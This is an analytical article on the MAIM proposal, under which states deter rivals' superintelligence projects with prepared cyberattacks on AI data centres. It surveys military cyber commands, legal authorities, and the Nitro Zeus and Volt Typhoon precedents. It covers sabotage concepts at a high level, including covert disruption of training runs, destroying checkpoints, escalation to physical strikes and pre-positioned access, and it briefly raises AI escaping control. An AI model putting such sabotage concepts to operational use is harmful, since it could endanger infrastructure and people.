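# Prepared military cyberattacks on foreign data centres as a deterrent against AI projects

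## The proposal to deter AI projects with the threat of sabotage

Some strategists argue that states should hold cyberattacks ready against the data centres in which their rivals build advanced AI. In the simplest version, a government warns a rival that it will disable any AI project of a certain kind, such as one in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. The government's cyber command, a military organisation that defends its state's networks and attacks those of others, has already developed an attack on the rival's data centres. This prepared attack is kept ready to launch on order. If the rival believes the warning, it does not pursue the project and the command does not launch the attack.

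Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version of the idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. McKay, in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, described them as an AI safety expert, a former chief executive of Google and the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. It drew a good deal of criticism, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and directs.

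### Training runs, checkpoints and data centres

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's output improves. This process, called a training run, takes weeks or months of computation. Developers divide the work among many thousands of specialised processors (GPUs), which constantly exchange results and so work best when they are close together and joined by fast links. A training cluster can exceed 100,000 GPUs, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, and a single run may soon need as much as a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city.

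Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the largest would be very difficult to put underground because they give off so much heat and take up so much room. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) gives estimates for two large sites. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. The OpenAI and Oracle Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. The figures come from a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), they compare data centres that train and run military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and judge it plausible that states will come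 to target them in the same way.

Machines fail during a training run even when nobody attacks them, so developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, from which they can resume work. If they save one every hour, a sudden halt loses them at most an hour of computation, plus the time it takes to get the machines running again. An attack that only stops a run may therefore achieve very little, but one that destroys hardware or checkpoints may achieve much more.

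Data centres also matter after training, because finished models need processors to run on. The project that Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about most is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all AI research and each generation designs the next. They picture a huge number of AIs working at the same time. To stop the project, an attacker would have to keep those AIs from running, which is a different task from spoiling one training run.

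### Denial, punishment and red lines

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade someone not to act. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good safe discourages burglary. Deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening a penalty beyond the act's failure, such as a prison sentence.

To compare deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, suppose a government values success in an AI project at 100 units, must spend 10 on the attempt, and expects to succeed half the time. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units to it. Under denial, if a rival's prepared attack cuts the chance of success to 5 per cent, the value drops to 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, and the project is no longer worth starting. A rival that relied on punishment would leave the chance of success at one half and would have to threaten an expected loss of more than 40 units.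 Sabotage has to be more reliable the more a government thinks superintelligence is worth. If success were worth 1,000 units, denial would have to push the chance of success below 1 per cent to make the expected gain smaller than the 10 units spent.

MAIM is mostly an unusual form of deterrence by denial. Denial usually means defences, such as walls or anti-aircraft guns, but here the state denies its rival success by breaking the rival's equipment. Proposals to protect American AI from foreign attack offer examples of deterrence by punishment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a US strategy for such protection a significant gap. It recommends that Washington commit itself to specific responses, including economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. Sanctions would penalise the state for a theft without reversing it.

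Either kind of threat needs a red line, an act that a state says or implies will bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as a red line for MAIM. They reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks) because the term is too empty to shape anyone's expectations. They do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This is weaker evidence for vague red lines than it seems, because a rival may have left the power grid alone for other reasons. Still, leaving a threat partly vague is common enough, and *AI Security Priorities* likewise recommends a detailed, largely classified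 policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific one for the public.

### Why rivals would sabotage rather than wait

The argument for MAIM starts from what a state could do if it alone possessed superintelligence. It could set superhuman AI scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They worry more about the pace of development than about any particular weapon. A state that develops and fields military technology much faster than its rivals can produce the next breakthrough before they have countered the last one, and it might eventually find a way round their nuclear forces. States have often lived with military inferiority, though they suffered for it. Hendrycks and Khoja think this inferiority would be far worse, since the leading state could dominate the others completely.

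In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure a rival such as Russia. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the people whose earlier criticisms Hendrycks and Khoja were answering. He explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that such a promise is hard to guarantee because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer bind the United States once it had the upper hand.

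According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the proposal, a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its rivals, while a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene whether or not it expects the project to keep control of its AI.

A rival state could still wait and try to catch up. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how fast a lead can grow, and the argument against it depends mainly on intelligence recursion. Two critics, Delaney and Peter Wildeford, had pointed out that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that automated its research could turn a gap of months into one that nobody can close. They estimate that it would take months to years to get from the start of a recursion to superintelligence. That gives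 a rival time to notice and act, but if it waits until the results are plain, it may no longer have an effective response.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in Time that accompanied the paper, applies this reasoning to a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken the American laboratories and is close to building a superintelligence that could go on improving itself. The essay argues that the United States would be in mortal danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, and that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to stop it. Xi Jinping could be expected to do the same if the Americans came close, and so could Vladimir Putin, who has even more reason to stop others because he has little chance of getting there first.

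A state with a motive to sabotage AI projects must also be able to damage them, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be easy. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in a few conspicuous places, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a fragile chain of companies. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow and would take money and effort that developers would rather spend on staying ahead.

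This is why the proposal calls MAIM the default condition, which no treaty has to create. On this view, the great powers already have the motive and the means to disable one another's AI projects, and they will realise this when one of them gets close to superintelligence. How orderly the arrangement will be is still open. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on how sabotage would escalate, talk continually about red lines, and let one another verify what their data centres are doing. They also advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a bid for dominance.

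The word "default" covers a prediction and a recommendation, and Delaney separates them. He breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- China will then attack American AI projects, and delay them by at least six months.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

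He gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and the other two about 60 per cent each, assuming in each case that the earlier claims hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore roughly 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the claims affect one another, since China would be less inclined to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. Separating the claims may be more useful than the estimates, because someone can believe that states will sabotage one another's AI projects and also believe that the world will be worse for it.

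The proposal is also unclear about whether states should carry out sabotage or only threaten it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* has them "preventively sabotage" competing projects, whereas the essay in Time has them threaten to. The two are easy to confuse because both use the same prepared attack. But a threat that deters never has to be carried out, so a state that launches the attack has already failed to deter, even if it goes on to stop the project.

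### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible measures against an AI project from least to most severe. A state would escalate only as far as it had to.

The state begins with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing. If the findings are alarming, the state moves to covert sabotage, which disrupts training and makes the finished model perform poorly. The developers may blame bad luck, since training runs often go wrong without sabotage. When covert sabotage is no longer enough, the state launches an overt cyberattack to halt work at the data centre. The next step is a physical strike on the building. The final step is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI and so relies on punishment rather than denial.

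The proposal holds that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To keep it that way, it advises states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks, so that a government facing a dangerous project has other options to try before missiles. The essay in Time makes the same recommendation to the United States and adds closer surveillance of foreign AI programmes. A government that has only spies and bombers must choose between watching the project and starting a war over it, whereas one with a range of cyberattacks can start with a small attack. Hendrycks and Khoja value this as a form of communication, because a small attack shows the rival that it has crossed a red line that talks failed to make clear.

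Other writers have drawn up similar escalation ladders. Delaney's starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, then moves through unattributed physical sabotage, the assassination of researchers and missile strikes to the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, suggests that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development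 of AGI* reports that missiles and bombs are his final and most dangerous option, although its headline presents them as the plan. Stokes is concerned with AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, so a government that adopted his trigger could start escalating much sooner than one that followed Hendrycks.

Physical attacks on data centres have already happened, although for other purposes. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Services failed across the region. The attacks confirm that large data centres are exposed to fairly cheap weapons, but they did not test MAIM, because Iran had not demanded that anyone give up an AI project.

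### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the resemblance is partly a teaching device. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. They themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. This comparison fits better because the saboteur in MAIM is more like a state trying to prevent a rival from getting the bomb than one of two states that already have it.

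A nuclear power has to protect enough of its arsenal to strike back after being attacked, whereas a state that relies on MAIM needs an attack that works at a particular time, after the project has become alarming and before it succeeds. Identifying the attacker also matters less under MAIM. A government cannot threaten nuclear revenge unless it can tell who struck it, but a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it could never prove which rival was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point in reply to critics who had faulted MAIM because cyberattacks are hard to trace. The essay in Time had confused the matter somewhat by warning that destabilising projects would "provoke retaliation", although Hendrycks and Khoja later said MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

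Like MAD, MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable. The advice against heavily hardening AI projects has a precedent in the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. But MAD has lasted for decades, while Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM last for some years, until states can verify one another's AI work and have a more stable arrangement to rely on.

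### Who would prepare the attacks

The proposal assumes that a state has already prepared the attacks. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubted that governments would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that little foresight is needed. They write that a cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", because its mandate is to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They add that intelligence agencies would routinely watch foreign AI projects.

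Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is persuasive as a claim about institutions. An organisation whose job is to prepare disruptions could put a large data centre on its target list without believing in superintelligence, simply because the building matters to the rival's economy or army. But Hendrycks and Khoja infer from the organisation's mandate that it prepares such attacks, and cite no order, budget or operation directed at an AI project. Political leaders would also still decide whether to launch an attack, and they may want a much stronger reason to launch one than to prepare one.

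## Military cyber commands and the attacks they are known to have prepared

Hendrycks and Khoja expect cyber commands to routinely prepare attacks on AI data centres. How plausible this is depends partly on what the commands are for and what attacks they have prepared before. Governments publish a fair amount about the commands' structure and budgets but almost nothing about their targets. The best evidence about prepared attacks comes from a leaked presidential directive, a documentary film, and the companies and agencies that found Chinese intruders in American networks.

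### US Cyber Command

US Cyber Command is the best documented of these organisations. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, ordered its creation in 2009. It is based at Fort Meade in Maryland beside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, and one general, currently Joshua Rudd, runs both. Rudd told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the double role lets him make and carry out decisions much faster. The double role also matters for prepared attacks, because access (a working way into a target's systems) that the NSA gains for spying can later be used for sabotage.

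The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists four missions for Cyber Command. It defends critical infrastructure and elections, defends the Pentagon's own networks, provides cyber operations for other military commands' campaigns, and works with allies. A prepared attack on a foreign country would normally fall under the third mission. For instance, if the Pentagon has a plan for war in the Pacific, Cyber Command is responsible for adding cyber options to it.

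The people who would carry out an attack belong to the Cyber Mission Force, which had 133 teams and about 6,200 people when it reached full strength in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) notes that the Pentagon received authority for up to 14 more teams in 2022. Many of the teams only defend networks or provide analysis. The wider military cyber workforce is about ten times as large, but most of the additional staff have little to do with attack. The Government Accountability Office (2025) counted about 61,000 military and civilian staff in almost 440 organisations, plus over 9,500 contractors. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command.

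Rudd told the House in April that the command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than the year before, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). He did not break the number down. The total presumably includes much defensive work, such as the two dozen or so "hunt forward" missions on which American teams searched allies' networks for intruders, so it is a poor guide to how many attacks the command launches or keeps ready.

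Other evidence suggests that attack capacity is scarce. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations far exceeds supply (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (Lonergan and Montgomery 2026) attributes the shortage to how the force is staffed. Cyber Command uses the teams, but the army, navy, air force and marines recruit and train them, and each has higher priorities. A commission run by two Washington think tanks agreed in June that the present structure is insufficient and proposed a separate service with about 20,000 active-duty members.

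This shortage complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. A command that cannot meet its existing requests must choose among targets, and an attack on a foreign AI project would require the same few experts as attacks on air defences, ports and missile forces. Someone senior would probably have to give the AI project high priority.

Published American doctrine would have to be stretched to justify sabotaging a foreign laboratory for training an AI model. Since 2018 the Pentagon has followed a concept called "defend forward", under which it disrupts hostile cyber activity close to its source instead of waiting for it to reach American networks. The White House used stronger language in its March 2026 strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, promising to use the full range of offensive and defensive operations. Analysts differ on how new this is. Mondaq's *Trump Administration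 Releases Cyber Strategy* treats the emphasis on offence as consistent with defend forward, whereas *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers disruption before an adversary acts a major departure. On either reading, the intended targets are people who are attacking or about to attack the United States through its networks, and a laboratory that is training a model has not attacked anyone.

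### China, Russia and Britain

In April 2024, China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015, and made the Cyberspace Force a separate arm under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. A defence ministry spokesman described the Cyberspace Force's work as protecting China's "cyber borders", detecting and countering intrusions, and safeguarding the country's information security. China has not published the force's size or budget.

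Chinese military writing is less purely defensive than the spokesman's remarks. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from the army's Academy of Military Science, treats reconnaissance in a foreign network as preparation for attack because the two use much the same techniques. The state can also draw on people outside the armed forces. Rudd says China has a substantial military cyber force with capable support from domestic technology companies, and American prosecutors have charged 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers over global hacking campaigns, according to Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026). In August 2026 Beijing made its first revision since 2010 to its law on mobilising civilians and civilian resources for national defence. An opinion article in Fair Observer presents this as a possible step towards a "people's war" in cyberspace,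 though the revision concerns mobilisation in general.

Russia's record of sabotage is the clearest of the four. Its military intelligence service, the GRU, has several units that attack foreign networks. Western governments blame Unit 74455, often called Sandworm, for cutting power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for some hours in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later. They also blame it for NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. Unit 26165 is better known for espionage and for stealing and leaking the emails of American Democrats in 2016. Unit 29155, which Western governments link to assassinations and bombings in Europe, added a cyber branch that destroyed data in Ukrainian government systems shortly before the 2022 invasion.

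The GRU does not publish the size of these units. Russian military theorists write about "information confrontation", which covers both attacks on computers and attempts to influence what people think. The defence ministry's 2011 public statement on the subject barely mentions attack, so the units' past operations are more informative than official publications. Much of the damage from NotPetya fell on companies that had no part in the war, which suggests that an attack prepared against one building may spread beyond it.

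Britain founded its National Cyber Force in 2020 as a joint organisation of the defence ministry and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The force is based at Samlesbury in Lancashire, and the government has planned to expand it to about 3,000 people. In 2023 it published an unusually frank account of its methods, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. The central idea is the "doctrine of cognitive effect", under which the force disrupts an adversary's information and communications so that the adversary loses confidence in them and makes worse decisions. Sometimes the force intends the target not to notice the interference.

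This doctrine suits the covert sabotage in MAIM rather well, since developers whose training runs kept failing might stop trusting their machines or their staff. But a government that does not know it is under attack cannot take the attack as a warning, so the doctrine is less suited to deterrence.

### Who may order an American operation

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in October 2012, governed US cyber operations for most of his second term. The Guardian published the directive in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it. Only the president could approve an operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or serious retaliation. Officials also had to list foreign targets of national importance against which cyberattacks might offer a better balance of effectiveness and risk than other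 means. According to the directive, gaining access to a target could take considerable time.

President Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Under the earlier system, several departments examined a proposed operation and could delay it. The Congressional Research Service cites a Joint Staff official who reportedly said that NSPM-13 speeds up approval by giving the defence secretary certain powers "for a particular mission". The main change seems to be that the president approves a mission in advance and the secretary can then order operations within it.

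The limits of such a delegation are not public. Given what might follow, a president would almost certainly want to decide personally whether to disable a Chinese data centre, but that is a guess about politics, and the classified text may or may not require it. Gaining access to the data centre in peacetime would be a much less dramatic step, and the defence secretary might be able to order it alone. Outsiders can find it hard to confirm even a decision to stop operations. In March 2025 the secretary reportedly told Cyber Command to pause offensive operations against Russia for a day, and the Pentagon reportedly denied it.

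These orders are based on section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code, the title that governs the armed forces. The section requires the defence secretary to prepare military cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them in defence of the United States and its allies. Congress strengthened it in August 2018, and the amended text covers operations short of hostilities and outside areas of fighting. It lists deterrence and "preparation of the environment" among their purposes. Preparation of the environment is the military term for work that makes a later operation possible. In cyberspace it can include pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access in peacetime to be able to disrupt the target later.

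American law allows the Pentagon to prepare an attack on a foreign data centre before any conflict begins. Under the statute, the president or a delegate must still authorise each operation, and the operation must defend the United States or an ally. The statute lists responses to malicious cyber activity as one example of such defence. Government lawyers could argue that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous enough to make sabotage defensive, but the argument would have no obvious precedent, and Congress was thinking of hackers when it passed the law.

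Covert action by intelligence agencies follows different rules, set out in Title 50 of the US Code. Covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary and ensure that the intelligence committees of Congress are informed. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether these included secret military operations in someone else's network. Congress declared in 2018 that they do.

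Cyber Command can therefore pre-position in secret without a presidential finding. It answers to the armed services committees, and under section 395 the defence secretary must notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would need a finding to do the same work if its aim were to sabotage the target. But a finding can be broad. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had signed one in 2018 that let the CIA choose many of its own cyber operations against countries including China, Russia and Iran, without asking the White House to approve each one.

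A president who wanted to sabotage an AI project could therefore use the CIA for an operation that the government never meant to admit, or Cyber Command for one that it might want to acknowledge or threaten openly beforehand.

### Nitro Zeus

The nearest American precedent for a large prepared attack is Nitro Zeus. David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times in February 2016 that the plan was to disable Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid. Planning began in the early years of the Obama administration, when officials feared that diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme would fail and that Israel might bomb Iranian nuclear sites and draw the United States into a war. The plan was meant to give Obama an alternative to full-scale war if Iran struck at the United States or its allies.

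At their height, the preparations involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars. American operators gained access to Iranian networks so the attack would be ready if the president ordered it. He never did, and the administration shelved the plan after Iran and six other powers reached an agreement on the nuclear programme in July 2015.

Nitro Zeus became known through Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days*. The film is about Stuxnet, the earlier sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Gibney's team learned of Nitro Zeus from people who had worked on cyber operations, and The New York Times then confirmed the outline separately with officials. The White House and the Pentagon declined to comment.

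The sources' claim that the attack could have disabled a whole country is hard to judge, because they are anonymous, an actor in the film speaks the combined words of several of them, and no document describing the plan has come out. Some officials apparently doubted whether the United States should carry out such an attack even if it could, since a blackout would have hit hospitals and households as well as radar stations. It is also unclear what happened to the access after the agreement, or after Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

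According to the Times, Nitro Zeus was America's plan in case the nuclear talks failed and a conflict followed. People sometimes mention only the first condition, but the second makes the plan an imperfect model for MAIM, in which a state attacks to stop a project before any war.

The same report described a smaller plan that is much closer to the attacks on data centres that MAIM would have states prepare, because it targeted one facility in order to stop one technology programme. American intelligence agencies had developed an operation against Fordo, an enrichment plant that Iran had built deep inside a mountain, partly to protect it from bombs. The operation would have delayed or stopped enrichment by destroying the computers the plant depended on. It was to be a covert action, so the president could have authorised it even without a wider conflict.

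Neither plan was a deterrent in the ordinary sense, because the United States kept both secret. There is no sign that it warned Iran of cyberattacks on its power grid or on Fordo if it kept enriching uranium. After Stuxnet, Iranian leaders had good reason to suspect such plans, and that suspicion may have affected them. But the 2015 nuclear agreement followed years of sanctions and threats of bombing, and nobody has shown that fear of a cyberattack contributed to it.

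### Volt Typhoon

China has done something comparable in the United States. A group of hackers that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, and that the American government says works for the Chinese state, gained access to communications, energy, transport and water systems across the country and in Guam, the Pacific island with some of the most important American bases near Taiwan. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024 the agencies said the group had had access to some networks for at least five years.

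The agencies concluded, largely from the choice of targets, that the purpose was disruption in a major crisis or war. A small water company offers a foreign spy little intelligence, but disrupting it might be useful in wartime. Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, told the House Armed Services Committee that the access would let China disrupt military logistics and delay the deployment of American forces. The obvious case is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States came to the island's defence, a few days of confusion at ports and pipelines might matter a good deal.

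*The Cyber Gap* (September 2026), by Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China also wants to use its access in peacetime, as leverage over American decisions. On this view the access works a little like a threat, since an American president who knows that the water and power might fail could be more cautious over Taiwan. The evidence for the wartime purpose is stronger. The hackers took great trouble to stay hidden, whereas an attacker who wanted leverage would presumably want the victim to know about the access.

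Beijing denies the accusations, and in several 2024 reports China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention and attributed the activity to a criminal ransomware group. The denial is hard to reconcile with the detailed findings of several governments and private companies, and American officials who met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in December 2024 reportedly thought they had heard an indirect admission. It is less certain which Chinese organisation is responsible. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the hackers had ties to the People's Liberation Army, but the agencies have referred only to the Chinese state in their public warnings.

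It is also unclear how much damage the access would allow. Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have shut anything down. Intruders in a water utility's office network cannot necessarily stop the water, and the agencies' warnings dealt partly with how they might move from that network to the systems that control the supply. Sutton often speaks of Volt Typhoon together with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group. This makes the evidence of planned sabotage look larger than it is, because Salt Typhoon has mainly spied on telecommunications companies.

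Sutton told the committee that the groups had persisted even after they were discovered, and Rudd described work against Chinese efforts to pre-position in infrastructure as continuing in 2026. Ferren and colleagues write that American offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but have not meaningfully reduced China's capacity to mount more.

| | Nitro Zeus | Volt Typhoon |
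|---|---|---|
| State | United States | China, which denies it |
| Targets | Iranian air defences, communications and power grid | US communications, energy, transport and water systems |
| Contingency | War after failed nuclear diplomacy | War or major crisis, probably over Taiwan |
| How it became public | A film and a newspaper, after the plan was shelved | Microsoft and government agencies, while the access was in use |
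| Known disruption | None | None |

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Cyber Command took part in attacks in 2026. On 3 January, American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Operation Absolute Resolve. Parts of the city lost power during the raid, and President Trump and other officials suggested that a cyberattack was the cause. Otto reports that experts who spoke to the news site CyberScoop thought cyber operations might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks could plausibly explain the blackout on their own.

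Rudd confirms that the command combined "cyber effects and intelligence" with the raid but does not specify the effects. Sutton presents the operation as the best example of combining different kinds of attack and stresses that no Americans died. Neither account establishes what turned off the lights.

The command then took part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began at the end of February. Nextgov reports that Rudd named it, alongside Venezuela, as a prime example of how cyber operations now fit into larger military ones. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, has also acknowledged the command's role in earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Even fewer details of the effects are available than for Venezuela.

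These operations make it more credible that an American president would order a prepared attack. They are much weaker evidence that an attack could stop an AI project by itself. In Caracas the blackout had to last for only one night, and aircraft and soldiers carried out the rest of the operation. In Iran the cyber operations accompanied a bombing campaign. Sabotage under MAIM would have to keep a data centre from doing its work for weeks or months, with no troops on the ground. In September Sutton described cyber operations of this kind as something leaders could use below the level of armed conflict, before resorting to physical force. Hendrycks and his co-authors put them at roughly the same point on the escalation ladder.

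### Plans, money and private hackers

The Pentagon was due to explain its approach in a new cyber strategy, its first since 2023. Sutton told Congress in April that the strategy would give the president more options to deter or defeat adversaries. On 2 September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* cited three people familiar with the plan who expected its release early the following week, though two warned that the date could change. By early December, there was still no public report of its release. Officials had indicated that the strategy would make cyberattacks a normal part of military planning, alongside airstrikes, and would come with an action plan. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort but did not describe them.

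Cyber Command requested $138 million for a programme called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million in fiscal 2026, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. That is nearly 28 times as much, but only about 3 per cent of the $4.1 billion requested for the command. The budget documents describe tools that would help the command's own operators sort through large amounts of data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than people can alone. Such tools might eventually make it easier to prepare attacks on any target, including a data centre, but the request does not mention foreign AI projects.

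A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026, "Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime", allows private American companies that pass government vetting to break into foreign networks to collect intelligence or to disrupt and destroy systems. The targets are criminal groups, and the authority runs through federal law enforcement agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*. Nothing in the published descriptions would let a company sabotage a foreign government's AI project or a foreign AI laboratory. In September the Justice Department was still working through the rules, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*.

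### Evidence of attacks prepared against AI data centres

No published order, budget line, leaked document or official statement shows that any state has prepared a cyberattack to stop a foreign AI project. Investigators have not publicly attributed any intrusion into an AI data centre to this purpose either. Volt Typhoon gained access to electricity and water systems, on which data centres depend, so China could conceivably use that access against American AI. However, officials have linked the campaign to a possible war in the Pacific, and the targets fit that explanation better.

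Some of the public record indirectly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Obama's directive required officials to look for important foreign targets years before a race to superintelligence became a common worry, and the largest AI data centres would be natural candidates today. According to TechRadar's *‘American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace’*, the White House already includes data centres among the infrastructure it wants to protect, and a government that thinks its own data centres are worth attacking will probably think the same of its rival's. Nitro Zeus and Volt Typhoon also show that large states are willing to spend years, and a lot of money, preparing for wars that may never happen.

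This does not establish that military cyber commands have prepared similar attacks against AI projects. In both cases they were preparing for a war that military planners already expected, over Iran's nuclear programme or over Taiwan. Before anyone planned to halt an intelligence recursion in peacetime, somebody would have to decide that it was dangerous enough to plan for. Jacob Stokes, a former official, called in 2026 for an exercise on intervening against Chinese AGI. His call may be weak evidence that no settled plan existed, although he would not necessarily have known of one.

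The lack of public evidence should count for little either way. Nitro Zeus became public only after the government had shelved it, and Volt Typhoon had been in some American networks for years before anyone said so publicly. If a cyber command had gained access to a rival's largest AI data centre in 2024, it could still be keeping that access secret at the end of 2026.

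## Keeping an attack usable, and the cost of revealing it

Access that a cyber command gained in 2024 might well have stopped working by the end of 2026, even if nobody had discovered it. A prepared cyberattack, unlike a missile, can stop working because its target changes. It depends on the details of one particular target, and the people who run that target keep changing them, often for reasons unrelated to security. To threaten an AI project for years, a command would have to keep regaining access. It would also have to persuade the rival that the attack existed without helping the rival to remove it.

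### Why access expires

An attacker needs access and a program that does the damage, and each has to fit the target. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, contrast this with a bomb, which works on an aircraft hangar, a munitions factory or a hospital. Stuxnet infected computers around the world but did damage only at Natanz, reportedly because its developers wrote it for one model of industrial controller. An attack designed for one data centre might likewise do nothing in another, or in the same one after a refit.

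An attacker can lose access in several ways. A manufacturer's routine update may happen to remove the flaw the attacker used, or the owner may replace the machines, as AI developers do when they want better processors. A security team may find the intruder. Outsiders can also end access by accident. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish what appeared to be stolen NSA hacking tools, which allowed software companies to repair the flaws the tools relied on. Since 2018 Cyber Command has deliberately exposed its opponents' hacking programs in a similar way, publishing samples so that defenders can recognise them.

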